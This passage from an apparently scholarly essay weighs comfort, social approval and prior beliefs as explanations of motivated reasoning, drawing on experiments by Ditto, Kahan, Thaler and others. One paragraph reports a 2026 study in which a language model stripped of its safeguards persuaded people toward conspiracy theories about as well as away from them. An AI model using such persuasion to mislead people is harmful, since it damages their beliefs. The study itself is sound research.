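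Bénabou and Tirole's functional beliefs also include those that help a person convince others, as in Trivers's theory. So their distinction does not match the one between wishful thinking and the social account. Evidence that a belief is useful does not show whether its private or social usefulness explains why people hold it.

Their work also weakens one of the more natural arguments for the social account, that if beliefs cluster by group, group approval must play some part. Suppose the water in the resident's town is contaminated, and neighbours who deny it keep voting against a new supply. Their denial makes the truth worse for her, because she would have to live with bad water for years, and so gives her a stronger motive to deny it too. Her denial then makes the truth worse for the next person. Bénabou and Tirole call this pattern "Mutually Assured Delusion", and it arises where one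 person's denial harms others who can't easily escape. Where persistence helps the group, as in a campaign for a good cause, other people's optimism makes bad news easier to bear, so the delusion limits itself.

They explain national ideologies in a similar way. People who expect to depend on a large state have a motive to believe it works well, and people who expect to buy health care privately have a motive to trust markets. In a 2005 survey, 71% of Americans agreed that free enterprise was the best system for the future, compared with 65% of Germans and 36% of the French, although Germany and France have similar economies. Comfort may be part of the explanation, but Germans and the French also have different histories, schools and newspapers, which could produce the gap without any such motive.

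People in the same town often share both their stakes and their friends, so researchers would have to find people who have one without the other. A newcomer who has put her savings into a house near the chemical works, but knows nobody there, has a lot to fear from bad news and little approval to gain. A popular resident who is about to move away has little to fear and a lot of approval to gain. If comfort explains the town's belief, the newcomer should be more reluctant than the popular resident to accept that the water is unsafe.

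### Whether pleasant mistakes could help people survive

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), the psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that natural selection has favoured. They counted a false belief only if the belief itself was useful, which ruled out side effects of a useful system. They also excluded cautious policies that require no false belief. For example, someone can look both ways before crossing a quiet road without believing that a car is coming.

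They consider delusions, religious belief and self-deception in Trivers's sense, and find none of them convincing. Against Trivers they cite a preliminary study in which strangers talked briefly and then played a game where each could cooperate with or exploit the others. When participants could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on a measure of self-deception. If self-deceivers seemed more trustworthy, one would expect the opposite.

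The only candidates that pass are positive illusions, which are flattering beliefs about one's own qualities, control over events and future. These are common. Most people think they drive better than average, even people hospitalized by an accident. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs may help by making people try harder. For example, an athlete might have to believe she will win gold to have a chance of silver.

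McKay and Dennett don't think this argument shows that false beliefs are themselves useful. A smoke detector that goes off too easily is better than one that misses fires, but each false alarm is still a nuisance, and a detector that made no mistakes would be better still. Likewise, a tendency to overrate one's chances could be useful even though each failed attempt was a waste. The silver medallist is different because her false belief itself produces the extra effort. McKay and Dennett think love may be the most persuasive case. In one study, 95% of people rated their partners above average for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. An inflated opinion of a partner could keep two parents together while their children are young.

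Williams objects to emotional explanations of group loyalty because a private feeling does not by itself aid survival. The same objection applies to hope about one's health. McKay and Dennett accept the principle, though they do not defend the social account. They warn against confusing happiness with reproductive success, noting that males of some insect species are normally decapitated during mating. If a belief provides only comfort and leads to even slightly worse decisions, natural selection should have worked against it.

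Defenders of wishful thinking reply that feelings affect effort, as the athlete's confidence does, and that they also affect health. Brunnermeier and Parker cite research linking happiness with better health, and add that many economic settings favour people who take more risks. They also argue that the optimists they describe would be hard to exploit, because the bias shrinks when mistakes become expensive.

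There is suggestive evidence linking optimism to effort. Bénabou and Tirole report a study by Puri and Robinson in which more optimistic Americans worked more, saved more and were more likely to remarry after a divorce. But people whose careers are going well have reason to be optimistic, so their optimism may be a result of their success as well as a cause. And overconfidence did not predict better performance among the Australian schoolboys von Hippel followed.

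Even if happiness protects health, as that reply claims, evolution could have made people happier without making them wrong. McKay and Dennett discuss a similar problem about belief in gods who punish cheats, where selection might have produced honest behaviour more directly. They answer that the simpler solution may not have been available, because selection can only modify what already exists. That answer might work for happiness too, but nobody has the evidence to support it in the general case. Comforting beliefs can also damage health. A man who assures himself that a lump is harmless may sleep better but see a doctor too late.

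Krebs and Denton (2010), responding to McKay and Dennett, argued that a complete account of these illusions has to include the role other people play in creating and maintaining them. A child whose parents praise every drawing may grow up with an inflated view of her talent, and friends who flatter her may keep it going. That view would comfort her, but comfort wouldn't be the whole reason she held it. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett report that some commentators saw no convincing evidence for useful false beliefs, while others thought the evidence so obvious that it was misleading to present the opposite view as the default.

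### Late nights and refused apologies

A third reply drops the assumption that motivated reasoning has to be useful. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on LessWrong from January 2026, argues against the theory that motivated reasoning exists because it helped people negotiate with one another. The writer accepts that the theory fits some cases. A man who talks with friends for two hours when he had promised to collect his partner can defend himself more easily if he thinks his choice was reasonable. But many everyday cases don't look like negotiation.

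In the first example, someone who has been playing the computer game Civilization all evening knows at ten o'clock that it is time for bed, but starts thinking that this turn is a bad place to stop, or that half an hour won't make much difference. Nobody else is there to persuade. In the second, a person who has plainly done something wrong would gain most by apologising, but instead invents a story about being blameless. This person has an audience, but the biased reasoning makes the audience react worse.

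The writer's explanation is that people have two systems for evaluating plans. The older, short-range system looks for whatever will feel good soon. The newer, long-range system takes account of tomorrow, reputation and what other people have said is right. The short-range system tries different outputs until one leads to something pleasant. In humans, these outputs include thoughts that the long-range system then takes into account. If the thought "half an hour won't matter" happens to stop the long-range system's objections, the person keeps playing the game because of a deception that no one planned.

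On this view, motivated reasoning has always been harmful and survives because evolution has not had time to remove it. The writer gives several reasons to expect such faults. Human ancestors presumably developed civilisation almost as soon as they were clever enough to, so their minds were unlikely to be perfected already. Their brains were also still changing quickly, and people today differ greatly in intelligence. These are reasons to doubt that every mental habit is useful, but they don't show that motivated reasoning isn't. The theory predicts that other mammals should rarely reason in this way, since evolution would have had longer to correct an older fault.

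In a comment on the post, Byrnes doubts that motivated reasoning needs an evolutionary explanation. He compares it to humans' inability to fly. Nobody asks why that trait didn't disappear, because no small genetic change would give people wings. He thinks people avoid unpleasant thoughts because of how their brains plan, so removing the fault might require an entirely different way of planning. He also asks how anyone could tell whether a mouse engages in motivated reasoning. Without a way to tell, the post's prediction is hard to check.

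If Byrnes is right, the objection that pleasant feelings don't aid survival is much weaker. It assumes that the bias needs a benefit of its own to outweigh its harm, whereas on his view the benefit comes from the whole planning system. The social account could still explain why some biases are stronger than others, but it would no longer be needed to explain why people have biases.

Another commenter raised a problem for the two-planner theory. A gambler who thinks the next lottery ticket is a good bet, or a competitor who overrates her chances, seems to gain nothing from the mistake in the short term. The ticket costs money now, and any prize comes later. The commenter added that the belief itself might count as the benefit, as Brunnermeier and Parker propose. On their account, the buyer pays for some days of pleasant expectation. The two theories can be combined if the short-range system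 treats a pleasant thought as a reward in its own right.

They fit the gaming example less neatly. The player mainly wants to keep playing, and the thought that half an hour won't matter is useful because it removes an obstacle. Brunnermeier and Parker's model doesn't cover this, because nobody in it distorts a belief to change an action. They would say that the player enjoys expecting to feel fine tomorrow. A power cut that ended the game at half past ten would help to separate these explanations. If the thought served only to keep him playing, he should then readily admit that he has stayed up too late. If it was comforting, he should still prefer to think that the lost half hour won't matter.

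Some comments on the post describe how wanting something might bias belief even if the belief itself brings no pleasure. A designer of control systems compared people to a well-tuned heater, whose predicted temperature is always its set temperature. Trying to win would then involve expecting to win, and a person trying not to be in trouble would expect to have done nothing wrong. Another reader objected that choosing between actions requires predicting the result of each, and that no choice would be possible if every prediction were of success.

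A different commenter tentatively offered an answer to that. A planner that works backwards from a good outcome should change only its own choices, but it might mistakenly change its predictions too. Someone who wants both to keep playing and to be rested tomorrow would then lower their estimate of how likely a late night is to tire them, as if they could control that. This shows that the "wanting" version of wishful thinking needs an error in planning, while the "enjoying" version needs only a reward.

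Refusing to apologize is weaker evidence against the social account than late nights are. Denying blame may fail today but have worked many times before, when nobody could be sure who was at fault. Suppose it succeeds in 70% of a person's disputes, gaining them 10 units each time, and loses them 15 units in the other 30%. On average, denial brings 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 units, so a person could learn the habit from experience and then apply it even where it does harm. One commenter suggested another social benefit: getting people to go along with an obvious lie demonstrates power over them. That may explain some bosses and politicians, but it doesn't explain a man who argues with his wife about whose turn it was to buy milk and then spends the evening in silence. A wish to protect his opinion of himself explains his behavior at least as well as the social explanations do.

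### An imagined audience

The gaming example is harder for the social account to explain. The usual reply is that the player is justifying himself to an imagined audience, perhaps a parent or a future employer. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* anticipates this reply and answers that nobody starting from the theory would have predicted the example. Another reader suggested that the audience is internal, and that one part of the mind uses reasoning to persuade the rest. That is close to the paper's own two planners, and it gives up the social account's main claim, which is about how other people respond.

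People do react to imagined observers. McKay and Dennett describe an experiment by Bering and colleagues in which the researchers casually told some students that someone had recently noticed a dead student's ghost in the testing room. Those students were less willing than others to cheat on a competitive computer task, although they had little chance of being caught. The researchers didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts, so a vague sense that someone was there may have been enough. But the study measured cheating rather than excuses, and the fact that an imagined observer makes people behave better does little to explain why a man alone at night reasons his way into behaving worse.

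Defenders of the social account can explain any example if they may choose the imagined audience afterwards. They can say that a man who excuses his late night is answering a critical father, and that a man who scolds himself for it is trying to impress the same father with his high standards. To make the theory testable, they would have to say beforehand whose opinion matters to him and what excuses that person would accept. He should then make those excuses to himself, and they should change if he starts to care about someone else's opinion. A player whose wife is strict about sleep but relaxed about money should try harder to justify a late night to himself than an expensive purchase, even when she will never learn of either.

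A more modest reply is that people learn to make excuses in company and continue the habit in private. Someone who has found since childhood that excuses work may go on making them when no one is listening, just as people gesture while talking on the telephone. If so, excuses should be rarer or weaker in people whose families never accepted them. But comfort would still explain much of why the habit lasts, because the player gets no new approval when he is alone, and every excuse that works lets him take another turn.

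## The case that loyalty shapes belief without any motive

Comfort and approval are competing explanations of what motivates people to favour one conclusion. Defenders of the non-motivational account doubt that people have such a motive, at least in politics, where much of the evidence for it comes from. They think loyalty shapes belief only by affecting what people hear and whom they trust. But they have to explain the many experiments in which partisans seem to bend evidence to suit their side.

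### The same information for both sides

Most of these experiments use a matched-information design, in which researchers change one feature of a piece of information so that one version favours the participant's side and the other opposes it. If participants rate the favourable version more highly, the researchers call the difference partisan bias. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty fictitious studies of whether it deters murder. Both groups thought a study was better conducted when its results agreed with their view, although the method was the same. In 2003, Geoffrey Cohen found that Democrats and Republicans liked a welfare policy more if they had read that their own party's members of Congress supported it.

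*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 such experiments with 18,815 American participants. The average correlation between whether information suited a person's politics and how favourably they rated it was 0.245, so politics accounted for about 6% of the variation in ratings (0.245 squared). The paper's main question was whether conservatives were more biased than liberals, and it found no reliable difference (0.255 for conservatives and 0.235 for liberals). Correlations in individual experiments ranged from almost nothing to 0.70. They averaged 0.266 in published experiments and 0.139 in unpublished ones, so the true average may be somewhat lower than 0.245, although two other checks found no sign that weak results were missing.

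Dan Kahan and his colleagues, who hold a version of the social account, ran two of the best-known experiments. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by an ideology, and treats political outlook as a rough guide to the groups people do care about.

In the first experiment, published in 2012, 200 participants watched the same video of a protest. Some thought the demonstrators opposed abortion, and others thought they supported gay rights. Participants who disagreed with the cause were more likely to say that the demonstrators had obstructed and threatened pedestrians. Ditto and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37, well above the average.

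The second experiment, published in 2017, tested whether people could read a table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse. Among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of them improved compared with 75% of those who used it. People who compare only 223 with 107 may wrongly conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the labels so that some people saw a table that supported the ban and others saw one that counted against it.

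Partisans who could read the skin cream table correctly did worse when the numbers contradicted their views on gun control. Kahan and colleagues also reported that the political split was widest among the people who were best with numbers, which suggested that they were using their ability to defend their group's position. Ditto and colleagues calculated a larger bias for conservatives (0.35) than for liberals (0.07).

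The claim that people who are good with numbers are especially prone to this bias has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not find clear support for it. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. The simpler finding, that people read a table less well when it goes against them, does not depend on that claim.

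### What partisans want is also what they believe

Even the simpler finding may not involve a motive. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that these designs change two things at once. When a supporter of gun control sees a table that counts against it, she sees a conclusion that she doesn't want and also thinks is false. The experimenter can randomly assign the table but not her prior opinions. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) raise the same problem about climate change. A conservative who dismisses a climate scientist's warning may want it to be false, or may want the truth but think climate scientists are unreliable. He would give the warning the same low rating in either case.

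In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) answers a similar criticism from Jonathan Baron and John Jost. He accepts that what people believe after reading something should depend partly on what they believed before. His team therefore left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions afterwards, and kept those in which people judged the information itself. He considers it less rational to judge the quality of information by whether it agrees with what one already believes. Someone who used no other standard would accept whatever confirmed their beliefs and reject everything else, so they could never correct a mistake.

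A worked example shows that agreement with a prior can be a reasonable guide to quality. Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.5. If it is reliable, it is right 90% of the time, and if not, it is no better than a coin flip. The source denies a claim to which a reader had given a probability of 0.8. From her point of view, a reliable source would deny the claim with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the source is reliable:

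(0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13/0.38 = 0.34

A second reader had given the claim a probability of 0.2. He would expect a reliable source to deny it with probability 0.74, so he now thinks the source is reliable with probability 0.37/0.62 = 0.60. Neither reader cares whether the claim is true, but they disagree sharply about how reliable the source is.

Both readers still learn from the source when they reason this way. The source would deny the claim with probability 0.3 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false. Its denial therefore lowers the first reader's confidence in the claim from 0.8 to 0.63, even though she now trusts the source less, and lowers the second reader's from 0.2 to 0.10.

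Ditto's warning does apply to a mistake the first reader could easily make. She might mark the source down to 0.34 and then use that lower figure when updating her belief, which would count her prior twice and leave her at 0.70 instead of 0.63. If she did this with every source, she would become very hard to persuade. But she could make the same mistake about a claim in which she had no stake. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, even if the conclusion is something like "Roses are living things", which nobody has much reason to want to be true. This is called belief bias, and it could also explain the gun-control result. A participant who misreads the table at first has little reason to check her answer if it agrees with what she believes, but if it surprises her, she may look again and find the right one.

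The example works because the readers can't see whether the source is reliable. When people can see everything relevant, a prior has much less to add. Ditto gives three cases of this kind. People judged the same mark on a ballot to be a valid vote if it was for their own candidate but not if it was for the opponent. They also thought the same dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it. Someone who thinks the other party is dishonest can reasonably expect more dirty tricks from it, but this doesn't make a particular trick any worse. The third case is Kahan's protest video.

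The ballot case would be the hardest to explain without a motive, but its effect in the meta-analysis was only 0.04, with 100 participants, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 0.19 for dirty tricks and 0.37 for the protest. The protest video also requires the most interpretation. If a demonstrator steps towards a pedestrian, viewers have to guess whether he means to block her way, and what they already think of people who join such protests is relevant to that guess. So these cases support Ditto less than they first seem to.

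A later experiment by Jared Celniker and Ditto (2024) comes closer to separating preferences from prior beliefs. Participants judged the methods of politically contentious studies either before or after learning the results, and rated the same studies as more rigorous when they didn't know the results. In his psychology dissertation, *Believe What You Will*, Jettinghoff (2025) considers this some evidence for a motive, but adds that a surprising result might still make an unmotivated reader suspect an error that the researchers hadn't reported.

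Ditto also argues that most people would call the pattern in these experiments bias. When his team described such results to 401 Americans, more than 90% agreed that they showed bias. About as many said the same of people who give an essay a lower mark because a woman wrote it. But the essay example also shows that bias doesn't require a motive, because a marker who assumes that women write worse essays is biased even if he would be delighted to read a good essay by a woman.

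The psychologist Keith Stanovich suggests that the motive may have influenced people earlier, when they formed the priors they bring to the laboratory. Williams replies that this may be true, but that the experiments can't show it because they start after the participants have formed their opinions.

### Trusting one's own side

In 27 of the 51 experiments in the meta-analysis, researchers kept the information the same but varied who endorsed it, as Cohen did with a welfare policy. Ditto concedes that experiments on support for policies could be explained without motives, because someone who knows little about a policy may sensibly rely on a party they trust.

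Neil Levy defends this kind of deference. Most people could not assess the evidence on climate change or trade even if they had all of it, so they have to rely on somebody. Levy thinks it is reasonable for them to rely on people who share their values, because such people have less reason to deceive them. A voter who follows her party on a technical question may therefore be trying to get the answer right in the only way she can.

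Differences in trust can even cause a single report to move people's beliefs further apart. Suppose one neighbour is 80% confident that the town's water is safe and another is 20% confident. A government agency announces that it is unsafe. The first neighbour thinks enemies of the plant run the agency and that it says the opposite of the truth 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her confidence that the water is safe should rise to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. The second neighbour thinks the agency is right 90% of the time, so his confidence should fall to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 3%. An observer might easily conclude that both believed what they wanted to believe.

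Levy's argument is stronger when the risk is deception than when it is error. A friend who shares the first neighbour's values is unlikely to lie to her about the water, but may know no more chemistry than she does. Shared values also don't explain why she came to think so badly of the agency. She might have good reasons, her friends at the plant might have told her it was bad, or she might have found that belief convenient. In the last case she does have a directional goal, but it has affected her trust in the agency instead of her reading of the report.

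### Whether arguments move committed believers

Williams acknowledges that later studies have mostly found that people revise even strongly held political beliefs when they meet good evidence against them, including evidence that reflects badly on their own side. Some early research had suggested that corrections could backfire. If directional goals were very strong, counterarguments should have little effect on committed believers.

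Conversations with language models provide some of the most striking evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief also fell among people who said the theory was important to them. Earlier attempts at persuasion may have done less well because a general rebuttal often misses a particular believer's reasons.

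In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers found that the conversations stopped working when they prevented the model from using facts and evidence. Another study that year, by Esther Boissin and colleagues, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human, so people were not just deferring to a machine they regarded as neutral. In 2026, Costello and colleagues had a model argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Without its usual safeguards, the model was about as good at strengthening belief as at weakening it. This suggests that people will follow a well-argued case in either direction, although participants who were unsure may have had little preference to overcome.

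These results fit the non-motivational account well, since they suggest that many believers hadn't heard good answers to their reasons, but they don't show that motives are absent. In the formula q = p + v/k, an argument that lowers p by 0.2 also lowers q by 0.2, whatever v is. Motivated and unmotivated believers would therefore lower their confidence by the same amount, and the motivated ones would still be too confident. Williams's press secretary theory also predicts that partisans will respond to evidence. A more informative test would compare equally strong arguments for and against a belief that people clearly want to keep. If both arguments changed people's confidence by the same amount, the case that people evaluate arguments with a directional goal would be much weaker.

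### Williams on the direction of bias

Williams accepts that the classic experiments don't rule out explanations based on priors and trust. But he thinks demanding an experiment that rules them out sets the wrong standard, because a critic who is inventive enough can always suppose that participants hold beliefs that would make their answers reasonable. He would rather ask which theory best explains all the evidence.

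His main argument is that reading different newspapers and trusting different experts could explain why Democrats and Republicans disagree, but not why each side's errors tend to make it look good. His press secretary theory predicts that pattern.

Williams considers an obvious answer from defenders of the non-motivational account, which is that politicians and partisan journalists have strong reasons to flatter their own side, and ordinary supporters may trust them in good faith. Millions of people could then pick up the slant of a few thousand motivated professionals without having any motive themselves. Some people may also choose a party because of what they already believe, such as that it manages the economy better. Williams would reply that partisanship usually shapes beliefs more than beliefs shape partisanship. He cites research in which voters quickly changed their opinions after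 their party changed its position, but voters who trusted their party's judgement would also do this.

Williams has two further replies to the idea that supporters simply absorb a slant. One is that people are usually careful about whom they believe when they want the truth, and the slant in partisan media is obvious, so it is puzzling that they would trust such sources in good faith. This has some force, but a reader may know that her newspaper is slanted and still think it more honest than the alternatives.

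His other reply is that people favour their own side even when no journalist guides their interpretation. He relies partly on the experiments with ballots, dirty tricks and the protest video, so the problem of priors applies here too. He also cites research by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014), in which people's beliefs about the reality and risks of climate change depended on whether the issue came with policies their party liked. This is better evidence, because disliking a policy gives someone no reason to think climate change is less real or dangerous. It isn't decisive, since participants might have inferred from the policy who was making the claim and how far to trust them.

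Williams's final argument is that the same pattern appears in international disputes, ethnic rivalries and sport. In a classic 1954 study, Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril found that students from two rival American universities saw the same rough football match very differently. Williams thinks defenders of the non-motivational account must either call the resemblance between politics and these conflicts a coincidence or claim that motives never bias any group, and he finds both options implausible.

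In almost every conflict, people know their own side better, hear its grievances first and trust its members more. These ordinary differences could lead partisans in politics, war and sport to similar beliefs without any motive. The recurrence of the pattern therefore shows that it has some general cause, but not that the cause is a motive. Cases in which people join a side by chance are much more useful for testing whether a motive is at work, because those people have no history with the side. Williams's case is strongest where he can draw on experiments with randomly assigned advocates. These show that wanting to win an argument can bias belief, but not how much of ordinary partisanship works this way.

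The direction of a belief is still a useful clue when the belief flatters a group and no trusted source has supplied it. If the resident and her friends each thought of the same excuse for the plant on the morning of a bad test result, before hearing it from anyone, trust would not explain it, but their shared prior belief that the plant is well run might.

### Accepting weak evidence for a favoured conclusion

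An unmotivated reader may have good reason to doubt a study that contradicts what they know, but Jettinghoff sees no such reason for them to treat an anecdote as evidence just because it supports what they believe. He therefore asked people whether a logical truth-seeker would count various things as evidence about a policy.

In one experiment, 336 Americans read about a ban on concealed handguns and saw an economic study, a citizen's personal experience, an opinion poll and a pastor's opinion, all supporting the same conclusion. They counted an item as evidence 49% of the time when it suited their attitude to guns and 18% of the time when it didn't. The weak items showed this pattern as well as the study. People who counted an anecdote as evidence seemed to consider it more than a tiny scrap of evidence. Across three experiments, they rated its quality 2.0 on average on a scale from 0 to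 4, close to the 2.4 that a scientific study received from those who counted it as evidence.

Two more experiments, about taxes on the rich, produced similar results overall, though in the second the difference for the anecdote alone was too small to be reliable. Jettinghoff also asked half of the participants to classify types of information before they knew which side the information would support. Only about 2% said that a religious leader's opinion would be evidence. Afterwards, these participants no longer gave favourable anecdotes and opinions special treatment, but they still rejected unfavourable scientific studies more often than favourable ones. Jettinghoff allows that priors may explain some of this difference.

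He is too quick to say that priors can't explain the treatment of weak evidence. The reader who gave a claim a probability of 0.8 gave a source that denied it a 0.34 probability of being reliable. If the source had agreed with her, the same calculation would have given 0.60. She could therefore reasonably think that a pastor who agreed with her was better informed than one who didn't. But this works only if she already thought the pastor might well be reliable. If she had put the chance at 5%, his agreement would have raised it only to about 7%. Most of Jettinghoff's participants seemed to have a low opinion of pastors as authorities on tax, so priors alone probably don't explain why favourable opinions gained as much as they did. The results are moderate evidence for a motive, although the favoured conclusion was again one that people already believed.

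Jettinghoff's other finding challenges the assumption that people want their factual beliefs to depend only on the evidence. He asked people how much accuracy, morality, social ties and emotions should guide such beliefs, and gave examples to make clear that he didn't mean moral opinions. In a sample of 1,249 Americans chosen to resemble the population in sex, party and education, he classed 20% as empiricists, who put accuracy well ahead of everything else. Another 49% were moralists, who also approved of letting morality guide factual beliefs. The remaining 31%, whom he called indiscriminates, approved of emotional reasons too and, to a lesser extent, social ones.

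People sometimes say outright that they have judged evidence in this way. In a 2023 study by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo, some participants read a report that racial minorities left smaller tips than white people. They rated the quality of the research lower than other participants rated a report without that conclusion. They said they did so because considering such differences was disrespectful, and they thought it appropriate to let this affect their judgement. Priors alone don't easily explain these answers, but the motive was moral, and the participants may not have been trying to please anybody.

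Jettinghoff tested whether people who approve of biased belief are actually more biased. He gave people a test of emotional or analytic intelligence, then told them at random that they had scored 20 percentile points above or below what they expected. In two experiments with more than 1,200 participants each, only the indiscriminates changed their opinion of how useful the skill was depending on whether they supposedly had it. This design controls for prior expectations better than most, because the good and bad news differed from them by the same amount. But participants weren't asked how people should form beliefs until the end, so some may have adjusted their principles to fit what they had just done. The bias also protected their opinion of themselves rather than their loyalty to a group.

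The pattern changed when Jettinghoff studied a moral and political subject: why black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be in prison. In two experiments, all three types of participant were more willing to count anecdotes and opinions as evidence when these supported their own explanation. Empiricists did this as much as moralists, and indiscriminates did it least. People who approved of letting social ties guide belief were also less biased than others in both experiments, the opposite of what one would expect if they were distorting the evidence to fit in.

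## Whether comfort alone is enough to bias belief

Most beliefs that partisans enjoy holding also win their friends' approval, so evidence that partisans lean towards these beliefs can't show whether comfort or approval is responsible. The table sorts beliefs by whether they are comforting and whether they are socially useful. A belief counts as socially useful if holding it would win someone approval or help them argue for themselves or their allies.

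| Kind of belief | Example | Wishful-thinking account | Social account | Non-motivational account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and useful | Our party has run the economy well | Bias towards it | Bias towards it | No directional bias |
| Pleasant but useless | Most children with leukaemia survive | Bias towards it | No bias | No directional bias |
| Unpleasant but useful | Our opponents have let crime get out of control | Bias away from it | Bias towards it | No directional bias |
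| Unpleasant and useless | More people are dying in distant wars | Bias away from it | No bias | No directional bias |

An experiment that compares good and bad news about strangers tests both pleasant and unpleasant beliefs that have no social use. Unpleasant but socially useful beliefs could be the most informative, because seeking approval would favor holding them while seeking comfort would favor rejecting them, but clean examples are hard to find.

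### Good news about strangers

In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2022) tested whether people are biased towards beliefs whose only benefit is that they are pleasant. He asked participants what percentage of children with acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer that begins in the bone marrow, survive for at least five years. He also asked about infant mortality, deaths in armed conflict and how happy other people say they are. It is nicer to think that more children survive, but thinking so doesn't help someone answering an online study make friends or win arguments.

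Participants first give a guess that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose a woman guesses 60%. She then sees a message stating either that the answer is greater than 60% or that it is less. The computer randomly picks the source of the message, either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. She isn't told which, and rates the chance that it was True News. Accurate guesses and ratings improve her chance of winning a $10 bonus.

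This design avoids the problem of priors that affects most experiments on partisan bias. The woman thinks the answer is as likely to be above 60% as below it, so she should expect True News to send "greater" half the time, and Fake News to do so half the time as well. If she sees "greater", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from True News:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

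The calculation for "less" is the same. Because the woman chose the number herself, her prior for each message is 0.5, whatever she has read before. A general tendency to stick to old opinions or underreact to news would affect both ratings equally. If she trusts "greater" more than "less", she probably wants the higher figure to be true.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) used the same design to study politics. About 900 Americans who preferred one of the main parties rated news that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than news that suited the other party. The gap was reliable on eight of nine political topics and wider among strong partisans. Ratings on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, which suggests that participants trusted welcome news too much and unwelcome news too little. They also put more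 trust in news that they had outperformed other participants. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

Participants even trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political topics. Their first guesses tended to err in the direction they favoured, so True News messages pointed them back towards the correct answer, while Fake News messages pointed them further the same way.

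Some participants might have been cheering for their party instead of reporting what they thought. Thaler let half of them revise their guesses after seeing the message, and they moved more readily in their party's direction. He argues that people who only wanted to cheer would have given their party's answer the first time. This makes cheering a less likely explanation, although a determined supporter could have cheered in both guesses.

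Thaler's two good-news experiments found no sign that people believe good news more readily than bad. In total, 1,521 people gave 5,692 ratings, which averaged a 57.5% chance of being true for good news and 57.8% for bad news. In the main analysis, which compared each person's ratings with one another, good news came out 0.2 points lower, with a standard error of 0.7, so a real advantage for good news of more than about 1.2 points is unlikely (−0.2 + 1.96 × 0.7). In the first experiment, participants also rated news that suited their party 5.3 points higher, and news that they had performed well 8.5 points higher. If comfort had produced an effect even a third as large as the political one, about 1.8 points, the experiments should have detected it.

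An average near zero could hide equal numbers of optimists and pessimists. Thaler checked for this using people's first guesses, because someone who habitually leans towards good news should start out too hopeful. On the non-political questions, people whose first guesses were too hopeful trusted good news 0.7 points less than bad news, and people whose first guesses were too gloomy trusted it 0.8 points less. On the political questions, people whose first guesses erred in their party's favour trusted party-friendly news 7.5 points more, but for those who erred the other way the gap was only 0.4 points.

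The one clear exception was global poverty, where participants trusted bad news 11 points more than good. Thaler suggests the question may have made people compare themselves with others or think about politics. Leaving out this question raises the overall effect of good news to only 0.7 points, which is still indistinguishable from zero.

Perhaps the participants didn't care about the news. Thaler asked 167 other people whether news of this kind affects happiness, and 69% said that people are happier when they get good news. He asked another 303 people to predict how others reason. Most (65%) expected bias towards a person's own party, but only 36% expected bias towards good news, and 30% expected bias towards bad news. These surveys suggest that people distinguish what makes them happy from what biases them, but they don't measure how strongly the participants felt about the news. Someone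 may be pleased for only a few seconds to hear that more strangers survive an illness, yet care all year about how their party is doing. In the formula q = p + v/k, a very small v would produce a bias too small for the study to find.

Participants also knew that they would see the correct answers at the end, so they had only a few minutes to enjoy a false belief. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, this would weaken the bias. But the participants who answered political questions also expected to see the answers, and they were still biased.

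Thaler concludes that happiness is not enough to bias belief and that self-image, social motives or some effect on behaviour must be involved. Grouping self-image with social motives overstates how much the self-image result favours the social account, since a high opinion of oneself is also pleasant in private and these participants had nobody to persuade. The study shows that pleasant beliefs about strangers don't produce noticeable bias, but leaves open whether pleasant beliefs about one's own life do.

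### When the danger is one's own

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used the threat of electric shocks to make people anxious. In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew that one of the two tilts could lead to a shock. If the pattern had that tilt, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. The researchers adjusted the shock until each person rated it between 7 and 9 on a pain scale with a maximum of 10.

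Participants could win money for accuracy, and their answers had no effect on whether the shock came, so they had reason to report the tilt accurately. But those who believed they had seen the safe tilt could spend the eight seconds in less fear.

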